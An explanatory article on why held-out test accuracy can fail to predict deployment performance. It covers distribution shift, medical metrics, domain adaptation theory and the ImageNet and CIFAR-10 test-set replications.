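# Why Held-Out Test Accuracy Can Fail to Predict Performance in Deployment

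## What a held-out test score measures

Machine learning makes software from examples. To build a program that spots pneumonia on chest X-rays, developers collect thousands of X-rays that doctors have labelled, and a training algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers match the labels. The result is a *model*, a rule that takes an input, such as an image, and returns an answer. Developers then judge the model on a *held-out test set*, labelled examples from the same source as the training data but not used in training. If the model gets 94% of them right, the developers report 94% accuracy in their paper or sales brochure.

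After testing, people use the model on unlabelled cases, often in another place and always at a later time. Its accuracy on these cases is sometimes close to the test score, sometimes far below it, and occasionally above it.

Testing on held-out data reveals whether a program has only memorized its training examples. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the extreme case, a program that stores every training example and looks up the answer. It scores 100% on the training data but has to guess on anything new. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) trace the spread of held-out testing to the late 1980s, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, wanted a way to check years of grand promises about artificial intelligence. The agency set fixed problems with public training data and scored the entries on data the entrants had not seen.

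### The independent-draws assumption

The usual mathematics starts from a distribution D, which one can picture as an endless supply of cases, each an input x with its right answer y. For a model f there are two error rates, and Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, write them out much like this:

Expected loss: L_D(f) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y, for a case (x, y) from D

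Test loss: L_S(f) = (number of test examples with f(x) ≠ y) / n, for a test set S of n examples from D

Accuracy is one minus the loss. Developers can't observe the expected loss, because that would take an endless supply of cases from the distribution D, so they use the test loss in its place and assume that future cases will also come from D. Recht and colleagues write that this assumption "underlies essentially all empirical evaluations in machine learning".

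Freiesleben and Zezulka list three conditions that together justify inferring expected loss from test loss. The model must be independent of the test data, the test examples must be independent draws from the same distribution (i.i.d., or "independent and identically distributed"), and there must be enough of them. The first and third conditions are fairly easy to check. The i.i.d. condition cannot be tested directly, and they treat it as a guideline for collecting data that also limits the population to which the estimate applies.

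Developers usually create a held-out set by shuffling one dataset and splitting it in two. Shuffling makes the training and test sets alike, apart from chance differences, but it doesn't make either set resemble next year's patients. Cases from the same distribution as the training data are *in-distribution* (ID), and cases from a different one are *out-of-distribution* (OOD). Because the test set comes from the same data as the training set, an ordinary held-out score is an ID score.

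The examples in a test set may also not be independent of each other. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used a test set of 21,834 chest X-rays from only 6,161 patients. Two X-rays of the same patient carry less information than X-rays of two different patients, so the researchers calculated their margins of error by resampling patients instead of individual images.

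### How precise the score is

If the conditions hold, the test score differs from the true accuracy only by sampling error. The model gets each test example wrong with probability e, its true error rate, so its measured error rate on n independent examples has a standard deviation of √(e(1 − e)/n). This is largest when e is one half, where 10,000 examples give √(0.25/10,000) = 0.005, or half a percentage point. About 95% of outcomes fall within two standard deviations, so as a rule of thumb, 10,000 test examples measure accuracy to within one percentage point either way. Halving that margin takes four times as many examples.

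This calculation uses a large-sample approximation. *Dive into Deep Learning* also applies Hoeffding's inequality, which holds at any sample size and requires roughly 15,000 examples for the same margin. In practice, the margin is often smaller than the worst case. *Do Larger Fully Connected Neural Networks Generalize Better?* (2026) reports a network's accuracy on 10,000 test examples as 88.52%, with a 95% interval for the error rate of 10.87% to 12.12%, or about 0.6 percentage points on each side.

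That precision applies only to the test set as a whole. If some group of patients supplies 100 of the 10,000 examples, the same formula gives a margin of up to ten points for that group. Both margins also apply only to accuracy on D. A million test images from one hospital would measure accuracy at that hospital to within a tenth of a point, but the calculation would not cover a hospital across town that uses a different scanner.

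Reusing a test set also weakens the guarantee. A 95% interval misses the true value one time in twenty, so a team that tests 20 models has about a 64% chance that at least one interval misses, if the misses are independent. The team will also tend to pick a model whose score was high by luck. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) repeats the old advice to keep the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over, since a model built with knowledge of earlier test results is no longer independent of the test data. The amount of damage in practice is an empirical question. Freiesleben and Zezulka note that reuse does not always invalidate the estimate, though it can widen the error bounds considerably.

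### Ways the data can change

*Distribution shift* is any difference between the distribution a model was trained and tested on and the one it is used on. Researchers classify shifts by which part of the distribution changes. The table follows a scheme in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021). In it, p is the old distribution, q is the new one, and p(y | x) is the probability of answer y given input x.

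| Shift | What changes | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Which inputs occur | p(x) becomes q(x); p(y given x) stays | A cat-and-dog classifier trained on photographs meets cartoons |
| Label shift | How common each answer is | p(y) becomes q(y); p(x given y) stays | Flu gets commoner in winter, with the same symptoms as before |
| Concept shift | Which answer is right for an input | p(y given x) becomes q(y given x) | The usual word for a soft drink differs between parts of the United States |
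| Subpopulation shift | The proportions of groups that were all in the training data | The weight of each group changes | A voice assistant trained mostly on adults goes to homes where children do the talking |

Subpopulation shift can lower a score even if the model is as accurate as before on every group. For example, a model that is right 95% of the time on a group making up 90% of the test set, and 70% of the time on the remaining 10%, has a test accuracy of 92.5%. If the two groups are equally common in deployment, its accuracy there is 82.5%.

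The groups in such a calculation are often *domains*, meaning sources of data that each have their own distribution, such as a hospital, a camera or a country. In *WILDS*, a collection of datasets for studying shift, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) distinguish two cases. In one, familiar domains appear in new proportions. In the other, the data come from a domain that was absent from training, such as a wildlife camera at a new site. They also note that the distinction is not always sharp, since a domain can be present in training but very rare. Real deployments tend to combine several kinds of shift. A new hospital may have older patients (covariate shift), more disease (label shift) and doctors who use a different threshold for a diagnosis (concept shift).

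A model that had learned the right rule would lose little accuracy when its inputs changed, but models often learn a *shortcut* instead, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers broke the link between position and shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the objects' positions rather than their shapes. At least three rules fit the original data (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller). A test on pictures of the same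 kind cannot show which rule the network learned, however many pictures it includes, because every picture fits all of them.

*Dive into Deep Learning* describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. It had samples from patients, but blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so it used donations from university students as the healthy comparison. A classifier could have separated the two groups almost perfectly using shortcuts such as age, hormones or diet. Its accuracy on a held-out set from the same samples would also have been nearly perfect.

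### Accuracy and the other measures

Accuracy suits problems where the possible answers are about equally common. For a disease that affects one patient in a hundred, a program that labels every patient healthy is 99% accurate. Medical studies therefore use other measures.

Most medical models give each patient a score, and staff act when the score passes a chosen *threshold*. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that the model flags at that threshold. *Specificity* is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flags that are true cases, which is what a doctor wants to know when a patient is flagged.

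The *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require a threshold. It is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a random positive case than to a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It depends only on how the model ranks patients. *Calibration* is how closely predicted risks match actual outcome rates. Among patients given a 20% risk, about 20% should turn out to be ill. A model can rank patients well but be poorly calibrated, even on data similar to its training data. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence*, a study of deep vein thrombosis, five models had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.84, yet one of them overestimated risk and another underestimated it over parts of the range. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024) notes that calibration may matter less in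 internal validation, where development and testing target the same population. Poor calibration becomes a greater concern when the population changes.

Label shift gives the clearest example. Suppose a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is used on 1,000 patients, 10% of whom are ill. It flags 90 of the 100 ill patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones, so its positive predictive value (PPV) is 50%.

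Now take the same test to a clinic where 1% are ill. It flags 9 of the 10 ill patients and 99 of the 990 healthy ones, so 9 flags in 108 are right, a PPV of about 8%. Bayes' theorem gives the general formula, as set out in *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves*:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

where prevalence is the share of patients who are ill. Nothing about the test has changed between the two clinics. Its accuracy is 90% in both, and its AUROC is the same too, because ill patients still look the way ill patients looked and healthy ones likewise. Eleven out of twelve alarms are nevertheless false where it used to be one in two. Calibration goes as well: a model that correctly told the first clinic "50% risk" for a flagged patient would be wrong by a factor of six in the second.

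The example assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. Textbooks usually treat them as stable, but *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* adds that study design and the population's make-up can cause them to vary with prevalence. For example, a specialist clinic may see more advanced disease than a family doctor does, and advanced disease is often easier to detect. The example therefore shows the effect of pure label shift, and actual performance at a new clinic can be better or worse than the calculated figures.

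### Level, order and threshold

Whether a test score "holds up" in use is at least three separate questions, and they can have different answers for the same model.

Anyone deciding whether a model is good enough to use at all needs to know whether its score will stay at the same level in deployment. The score can change for reasons that have little to do with the model. When Chapagai and colleagues took a network trained on X-rays from a US government hospital and tested it on images from Hanoi, its average AUROC over ten findings rose from 0.829 to 0.893. They suspect the rise came from the labels, because five radiologists had agreed on each label in Hanoi, while software had extracted the American ones from written reports.

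Held-out test scores can also be used to predict how models will rank in deployment. A correct ranking is enough for a buyer choosing between two products, provided at least one of them is adequate. The ranking can stay the same even when accuracy changes. Recht and colleagues tested models on a rebuilt test set for ImageNet, a large photograph benchmark, and found that every model's accuracy fell while the ranking hardly changed. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore think ImageNet scores are safer to read as a ranking of models than as error rates that carry over to other image tasks.

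The last is whether a chosen *alarm threshold* still works. In the chest X-ray study, the same network ranked patients nearly as well at Stanford as at the original hospital, with an average AUROC over eight findings of 0.824 against 0.857. But when the researchers kept the thresholds they had tuned at the original hospital, sensitivity for edema, which is fluid in the lungs, dropped from 0.424 to 0.008. The network detected edema in only one of the 121 X-rays that showed it, although its AUROC for edema was still above 0.82. With some other thresholds, sensitivity rose. A second network's sensitivity for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, went from 0.495 to 0.700.

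*REDE* (2026), a study of gene-expression tests for cancer, describes how a change of laboratory platform or patient group can shift everyone's scores together. If every score drops by 0.3, the ranking of patients and the AUROC stay the same, but many sick patients who scored above the alarm threshold now score below it. A new threshold may fix this, but choosing one requires labelled local cases. Until then, the AUROC is a poor guide to what staff will experience. Nurses who work with a sepsis alert, for example, see only its alarms, not how it ranks patients.

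## What theory can guarantee when the data change

The margin of error on a held-out score applies only to cases from the test set's distribution. Theorists have spent two decades trying to extend it to other distributions. They call the distribution behind the training and test data the *source* and the one in deployment the *target*. Usually, the developer has labelled cases from the source but only unlabelled ones from the target. A hospital considering buying an X-ray classifier is in much the same position, because it has plenty of its own X-rays but nobody has checked the classifier's answers on them.

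### A bound on the target error

The best-known result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It applies to yes-or-no classification. Let H be the set of all models that a training method could return, for instance all linear classifiers over a given vocabulary. Then for every model h in H:

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ

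The source error is the quantity that an ordinary held-out test estimates.

The *divergence* d measures how much the source and target inputs differ. Any two models in H disagree with each other on some fraction of source cases and some fraction of target cases. Half of d is the largest gap between these two fractions across all pairs of models in H. If some pair disagrees on 3% of source cases and 20% of target cases, then half of d is at least 0.17. Unlabelled data are enough to estimate d, because checking whether two models disagree requires no labels.

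The last term, λ (lambda), is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any single model in H can reach. It is small when one model in H predicts well on both the source and the target data.

The bound follows from comparing h with h*, the model with the smallest combined error. Whenever h is wrong about a target case, either h* is also wrong or the two models disagree, so the target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target. By the definition of d, that rate is at most ½d above their rate of disagreement on the source. They can disagree on the source only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ, where λ is the sum of h*'s source and target errors.

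To estimate the divergence, Ben-David and colleagues train a second classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs. If it does no better than guessing, the estimate is near zero. If it is right about 90% of the inputs from each side, half the divergence is at least 0.8. Adding this to a 5% source error gives an upper bound on target error of at least 85%, which is useless because tossing a coin gives an error of 50%.

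### The term that needs labels

Suppose two hospitals see exactly the same kinds of patients, but their doctors use different diagnostic criteria and give opposite answers for 10% of patients. The divergence is zero because the X-rays are alike. But any model must be wrong about each of those patients at one of the hospitals, so λ is at least 0.1. A model that reproduces the first hospital's labels perfectly will be wrong 10% of the time at the second, and nobody could detect this from unlabelled X-rays alone, however many they had.

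Measuring λ therefore requires labelled target cases. Ben-David and colleagues concede that anyone with enough of them to measure λ accurately would not need to adapt a source model. A buyer with labelled target cases can also test the model on them instead of using the bound. By the formula for sampling error, 400 randomly chosen cases give the model's accuracy on target data to within about five percentage points, regardless of how the source and target distributions are related.

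In their experiments, the researchers trained linear classifiers to tell favourable from unfavourable Amazon reviews of one type of product and tested them on another type. They assumed that λ was negligible, which is reasonable because words of praise mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. But this is an assumption about language that the unlabelled reviews could not have confirmed.

Finite samples add one more term to the bound:

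4√((2v ln(2m) + ln(2/δ)) / m)

Here m is the number of unlabelled cases from each side, δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails, and v is the *VC dimension* of H, which measures its flexibility as the largest number of cases for which H contains a model to fit every possible labelling. The review classifiers used 1,600 words and word pairs, which gives a VC dimension of 1,601, and each product type came with between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews. With m at 5,000, this term alone is about 9.7, so the bound is uninformative, because an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing the term to 0.05 would take about 420 million reviews of each product type.

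Ben-David and colleagues say they had far too little data to get meaningful numbers from the bound. The divergence was still useful for ranking product types as sources of training data. The more easily a classifier could tell a product type's reviews from clothing reviews, the worse a model trained on that type did on clothing reviews.

### Reweighting the test set

Under covariate shift, where the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same, it is possible to do much better than a bound. Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the source and q(x) its probability in the target, and let e(x) be the probability that the model is wrong on x. Covariate shift means that e(x) is the same in both places. Then:

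target error = Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ p(x) × [q(x) / p(x)] × e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the source, with each case multiplied by the *importance weight* q(x)/p(x). A tester can therefore estimate the target error from the old test set by multiplying each mistake by its weight, without using d or λ.

Take a classifier for camera images that is much better by day than by night:

| | Share of test set | Share of field use | Weight | Accuracy |
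|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 95% | 60% | 0.63 | 95% |
| Night | 5% | 40% | 8 | 70% |

In a test set of 1,000 images, the model makes an average of 47.5 mistakes by day and 15 by night, for a test accuracy of 93.75%. After weighting, the day mistakes count as 30 and the night mistakes as 120. That makes 150 mistakes in 1,000, so the estimated accuracy in the field is 85%. This estimate requires no labels for the field images, only a count of how many were taken at night.

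However, this estimate is less precise than the raw test score. The night accuracy rests on 50 images, so its standard deviation is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 50), about 6.5 points, and the usual margin is 13 points either way. The margin for overall field accuracy is about five points, compared with 1.5 for the raw test score. Labelling more random images narrows the night margin slowly, because only one in twenty is a night image. Reducing that margin to five points takes about 340 night images, which means either labelling 6,700 random images or collecting images specifically at night.

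If the test set had contained no night images, the weight for night would be 0.40 divided by zero, and there would be no night results to apply it to. The tester would know only that 60% of field images are day images and that accuracy on those is 95%. Accuracy on the other 40% could be anything from 0 to 100%, so field accuracy could be anywhere from 57% to 97%, and testing more day images would not narrow that range.

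*Overlap* is the condition that every kind of target input also occurs in the source. Breitholtz and Johansson (2023), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, call overlap and covariate shift strong assumptions and say that covariate shift cannot be verified statistically. In the example, assuming covariate shift amounts to assuming that night images in the field are like those in the test. If the test images came from lit city streets and the cameras are installed on country roads, 70% is the wrong figure to weight. The tester can split the images further, into lit and unlit roads, but every split leaves fewer images in each group.

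### Computing the bounds for neural networks

Papers on this subject seldom report numerical values for their bounds. Breitholtz and Johansson list 25 published bounds, 22 of which contain a term that nobody can estimate without labelled target data, usually some version of λ. None of the 25 papers computed its whole bound.

Breitholtz and Johansson computed four bounds under deliberately favourable conditions. For one of their two tasks, which used chest X-rays, they built the source data by adding a fifth of the public ChestX-ray14 collection to another public collection, CheXpert, and used the rest of ChestX-ray14 as the target. This guaranteed overlap between source and target, with a largest importance weight of about 11. They also assumed that the weights were known exactly.

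All four bounds were still above 1, so they allowed an error rate of more than 100%. Much of the looseness came from the network's flexibility, as with the VC dimension above. These bounds grow with the distance between the trained network's weights and a reference point that must be independent of the data used to compute the bound, and training moves a network a long way from a random starting point. The bounds fell below 1 when the researchers trained the network briefly on part of the data, used the resulting weights as the reference point, and computed the bounds on the rest. Of the bounds that needed no target labels, the one based on importance weighting was then the tightest.

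The result is encouraging but narrow, because the guarantee covers the average of many slightly perturbed copies of the network, while a hospital would install only one. The importance-weighting bound also multiplies its sampling term by the largest weight, so it can become useless when a type of case is common in the field but very rare in the source. In practice, when researchers plot test accuracy against field accuracy for many models, the points often lie close to a straight line, which predicts field accuracy far more tightly than these bounds do.

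### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved limits that apply to every method that uses labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They considered three assumptions: covariate shift, a small divergence, and a small λ. A small divergence and a small λ together are enough for a guarantee, as the bound above shows, but covariate shift with only one of them is not.

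Their simplest example uses closely spaced points on a line, numbered in order. The source consists of the odd-numbered points, all with the answer 0, and the target consists of the even-numbered points, all with the answer 1. The models are thresholds, which answer 1 below some cut-off and 0 above it. A threshold can fit the source perfectly by answering 0 everywhere, but it is then wrong on essentially every target case. Yet the divergence is tiny, because no threshold can separate the odd points from the even ones. Covariate shift also holds, trivially, because no point occurs in both the source and the target. Only λ, which is close to 1, reflects the problem.

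Real inputs have the same property as those in this artificial example. Two photographs are almost never identical, so we can infer very little about the answers for new photographs from the assumption that the same input keeps the same answer.

The general proof uses two possible worlds with identical labelled source data and identical unlabelled target data. Every target answer is 1 in one world and 0 in the other. Whatever model a method produces, its target error rates in the two worlds add up to 100%, so it is wrong at least half the time in one of them. More data of the same kind do not help. The argument also applies to testing a finished model. A model that answers 1 on every target case is always right in one world and always wrong in the other, and a tester without target labels cannot tell which world is the real one.

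This is consistent with importance weighting, which needs only covariate shift and overlap, because the odd and even points do not overlap. Overlap would formally hold if each even point had a tiny probability in the source, but the weights would be enormous, and a test set of any realistic size would still contain no even points. The day and night calculation works because it sorts images into two large groups that both appear in the test set and assumes that images within a group are interchangeable.

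Reweighting during training can do harm. In another pair of examples from the same paper, the training method receives the same data, and only the target answers differ. Source inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1. With one choice of the paper's parameter, the right answer for the source is 1 up to 0.7, then 0 up to 0.9, then 1 again, and all target inputs lie in the last tenth. The best single threshold for the source is 0.7, which gives the answer 0 throughout that last tenth. Reweighting the source to resemble the target moves the threshold to 1, so the model answers 1 there instead. This cuts the target error from 100% to zero if the target answers are 1, but raises it from zero to 100% if they are 0.

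The theorems concern worst cases, and Ben-David and colleagues say that adapting models to new data clearly works in practice. Still, the theorems imply that a guarantee must rest on some knowledge from outside the data about how source and target are related.

A later bound needs only a modest extra assumption. In *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, Rosenfeld and Garg (2023) train a second model, the critic, to agree with the deployed model on source cases and disagree with it on target cases. The bound is the source error plus the difference between the critic's two disagreement rates and a margin for sampling. It holds if the deployed model's disagreement with the true answers increases from source to target by no more than its disagreement with the critic does. The bound was valid and never trivial across a wide range of benchmarks.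 It is only "almost" provable because nobody can check this condition without target labels, and the condition could fail in the two worlds above. The bound also depends on how strong a critic the training finds, a difficulty that *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* (2025) addresses.

### How many training domains are enough

A developer can collect data from many hospitals and hope the model will work at new ones, instead of adapting it to one known target. Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025) worked out how many hospitals, or domains in general, this takes in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* They assume that some model in H does reasonably well everywhere, for example with an error of at most 30% in every domain. They also assume that the training domains are a random sample from the population of domains. They want a single model whose error stays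 below a threshold τ in all but a small share of new domains.

The answer depends on the *domain shattering dimension*, which is the size of the largest set of domains that H can "shatter". H shatters a set if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, H contains a model whose error is clearly below τ on every domain in one group and above τ on every domain in the other. When the dimension is high, a model's success at the hospitals seen so far is weak evidence of how it will perform at the next one.

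With n training domains and dimension D, the share of new domains where the model fails is at most of order D/n, up to logarithmic factors, so halving that share takes about twice as many hospitals. No method can do much better in general. For a fixed margin around τ, D is at most proportional to the VC dimension, and it can be far smaller. For example, if all hospitals fall into ten types, and each model has nearly the same error at every hospital of a given type, then D is at most ten, however flexible the models are.

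The method behind this result picks the model whose worst error over the training domains is lowest. Minimizing average error over the pooled data can instead select a model that does badly in many domains. Dwork and colleagues give the example of one model with 30% error in every domain and another with no errors in half the domains and 50% error in the rest. The second has the lower average error, 25%, and would also win on a pooled held-out test, even though it does no better than a coin flip in half the domains.

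This theory does not produce usable numbers yet. The formulas leave out constants, and the researchers say that the dimension is generally hard to compute. The theory also requires a random sample of hospitals, which is hard to get because the hospitals that share data tend to be large research centres. Even with random sampling, passing at a few hospitals is weak evidence. A model that fails at 26% of hospitals has a one-in-twenty chance of passing at all ten hospitals in a random sample. To show with the same confidence that its failure rate is below 5%, a model must pass at 59 randomly chosen hospitals without a failure.

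In October 2026, *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) replaced random sampling with an adversary who chooses both the training domains and the new one. The motivating example is a rural clinic that resembles none of the hospitals that supplied data. No absolute guarantee is possible in this setting. If the training hospitals are all the same and the clinic is very different, there is little reason to expect what a model learned from the hospitals to apply at the clinic.

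The guarantee is only relative. Models are ruled out if their error at any training hospital exceeds a limit β. The learned model is then guaranteed to do at least about as well at the new clinic as the worst remaining model does there. This guarantee is strong when all the remaining models do well at the clinic, but a single one that does badly makes it empty.

The cost of this guarantee depends on how strict the elimination is. Suppose some model has an error of at most α, below β, at all k hospitals. If survivors must meet the limit at every hospital, the number of labelled cases needed grows in proportion to

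k × v × β / (β − α)²

where v is again the VC dimension. The factor k arises because, in the worst case, each hospital is the only one that exposes certain bad models, so all of them must supply plenty of data. If survivors may miss the limit at a share γ of the hospitals, 1/γ replaces k. With 100 hospitals and an allowance of 10%, that is a tenfold saving, and the developer can collect data from a random subset of them. The price is a weaker guarantee, since more models survive and the worst of them may be worse.

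Dwork and colleagues also found that, in the worst case, labelled cases from the new clinic do not reduce the amount of hospital data needed until there are nearly enough of them to train a model from the clinic's data alone. Testing a finished model at the clinic takes far fewer labelled cases than training one there, because the number needed does not depend on the VC dimension or on how the clinic differs from the hospitals.

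## Rebuilding the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets

Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, repeating the original collection and labelling as closely as they could, and ran existing models on them. New images from the same source, chosen by the same rules, are the mildest change in data a model can face, so held-out accuracy should carry over to them if it carries over anywhere.

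CIFAR-10 consists of 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes, such as cats, frogs and trucks. ImageNet has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. By 2019, researchers had been competing on both for almost ten years.

### Why reuse was a worry

Researchers often ignore the advice not to use the test set during development. They try a setting, look at the test score, and adjust. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) describes this as still common practice. A score can then rise because the model suits those particular test images, which is called *adaptive overfitting*. ImageNet's organizers guarded against it by keeping the labels of their official test set secret and limiting how often a team could submit entries. But most papers instead report accuracy on the validation set, which has public labels and no limit on use. Recht and colleagues rebuilt this 50,000-image validation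 set.

The damage from reusing a test set depends on whether the scores influence the models. Suppose a team fixes 1,000 models before anyone looks at a test set of 10,000 examples. Hoeffding's inequality guarantees, with 95% confidence, that all 1,000 scores are within 2.3 points of the true accuracies. With a million models, the margin widens to only 3 points.

Now suppose someone submits 1,000 sets of random guesses to a yes-or-no test with 10,000 examples, reverses every set that scored below 50%, and takes a majority vote. After the reversals, each set gets slightly more than half of the test answers right by luck, and the vote combines these small advantages. The vote gets about 60% of the test examples right but would get only 50% of new ones. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) draws the same contrast between testing many models at once and designing each model after seeing the earlier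 scores.

### Collecting the images again

CIFAR-10's creators had picked their images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million pictures that search engines returned for about 75,000 keywords. Recht and colleagues looked up the keyword behind every CIFAR-10 image and drew new images for the most common keywords in the same proportions. The proportions matter because objects in the same class can look very different. For example, the most common keyword in the airplane class is "stealth bomber", and a stealth bomber looks little like an airliner. One researcher chose images using the original student labellers' instruction sheet, and another reviewed the choices. The new set has 2,000 images.

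For ImageNet, the researchers downloaded 208,145 candidate photographs from Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied almost all of the original validation set. They chose photographs from the period just after the original collection ended, to avoid drawing on those left over from the original selection. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, they showed workers grids of 48 photographs and asked them to select the ones that contained a given object. At least ten workers judged each photograph, and the share who selected it is its *selection frequency*.

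The grids also contained some original validation images, so the researchers could measure how often the same workers selected them. They then picked ten new photographs per class, 10,000 in all, so that each class's selection frequencies matched those of its original images. They also checked every photograph by hand. In one round, about half of the new "great white shark" images showed museum models or statues, more than in the original set, so they replaced some with photographs of live sharks. They did not test any models on either new set until that set was finished.

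### Three reasons for a score to fall

Let S be the old test set and D its distribution, and let S′ and D′ be the new ones. Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's old and new loss into three parts:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

The *adaptivity gap*, L_S − L_D, is the amount by which tuning on the old test set makes the model look better than it is. The *distribution gap*, L_D − L_D′, is the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images. The *sampling gap*, L_D′ − L_S′, comes from the luck of the draw in picking the new images. (The paper calls it the generalization gap.)

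Sampling error is easy to rule out as the cause of a large drop in accuracy, because the margin of error for 10,000 images is about one point at the usual 95% confidence level and only about two points at 99.99%.

We can't separate the adaptivity gap from the distribution gap for a single model, because we can't observe L_D. Comparing models developed over many years provides more evidence. Later models followed more years of tuning on the same images, so if tuning caused the drop, they should lose the most accuracy, and a plot of new accuracy against old accuracy should flatten towards the right. Harder images alone would give no reason to expect this flattening.

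### What happened to the scores

Every model lost accuracy. The drops ranged from 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. A selection of the models shows the pattern:

| Benchmark | Model | Old accuracy | New accuracy | Old rank | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 1 | 1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 16 | 14 |
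| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 27 | 27 |
| CIFAR-10 | Random features | 85.6% | 73.1% | 31 | 31 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 1 | 3 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 21 | 21 |
| ImageNet | VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 43 | 44 |
| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 64 | 64 |

The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% on the original test set to 72.2% on the new one. Its top-5 accuracy, the share of images for which the correct label is among the model's five best guesses, fell from 96% to 90%. The winners of the ImageNet competition had top-5 scores of 89% in 2013 and 93% in 2014, so the drop equals about five years of progress.

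But the ranking hardly changed, and the new scores followed the old ones closely. In percentage points, the best-fitting lines are:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

For ResNet-152, which scored 78.3% on the old ImageNet set, the line gives 1.11 × 78.3 − 20.2 = 66.7%. Its actual score was 67.0%. ResNet-152 was one of the models used to fit the line, so this is a check of the fit, not a forecast. Both slopes are above 1, so a model one point ahead of another on the old ImageNet images was on average 1.11 points ahead on the new ones, and on CIFAR-10 the lead grew to 1.69 points. Heavy overfitting would instead shrink the leads.

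The straight line works less well for weak models. An older method that scored 35.1% on ImageNet should have fallen to 18.8% but got 24.1%. The fit improves when both accuracies go through Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why this might be. Give each image a difficulty and each model a skill s, and let the model get the image right with probability Φ(s − difficulty). If the difficulties follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, then:

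accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

A new test set has a different μ and perhaps a different σ, but both values are the same for every model. So Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) is a linear function of Φ⁻¹(old accuracy), and the ranking stays the same. "Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" presents this as an illustration, not as the true explanation, though later studies found similar lines under larger shifts.

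They also looked for mundane causes of the drop. About 8% of the old CIFAR-10 test images were near-duplicates of training images, and models got almost all of these right. Removing them would lower a model's accuracy from 93% to only about 92.4%, but the actual drop was more than 8 points. Retuning a VGG network's settings for the new images raised its accuracy from 85.3% to 85.8%. Another VGG network scored between 93.5% and 94.0% when the old training and test images were reshuffled into new splits, but 84.9% on the new test set. Most developers rely on such splits, so they would have had no warning of the drop.

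The researchers also trained networks to tell old CIFAR-10 test images from new ones, and the best was right 53.1% of the time, barely better than guessing. By Ben-David and colleagues' method, this suggests that the divergence in the previous section's theory is close to zero. Yet typical models lost 8 points of accuracy on the new images. With only 3,200 training images, the networks may have missed a real difference, and a buyer running the same check on a few thousand images could miss one too.

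People didn't seem to find the new images harder. Nine graduate students labelled the CIFAR-10 images that most models got wrong, 500 from the original test set and 115 from the new one, and on average scored 0.8 percentage points higher on the new images. The experiment was small, and the students' individual results varied by several points in both directions.

### Evidence from Kaggle

The slopes are evidence against overfitting as the main cause, but they don't rule it out. Recht and colleagues point out that tuning could have inflated every score by about the same amount, which would lower the whole line without flattening it. Testing for this requires new examples that actually come from the original distribution.

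Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, splits each competition's test set into a public part and a private part, usually at random. Contestants see their score on the public part each time they submit, but Kaggle reveals the private scores only at the end. A model that has overfitted to the public part should do worse on the private part, and when the split is random, a difference in distribution can't explain the drop.

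*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) compared public and private scores across 120 competitions. In 33 of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the two scores were close to equal. The exception was a robotics competition whose organizers confirmed that the split between public and private test data was not truly random.

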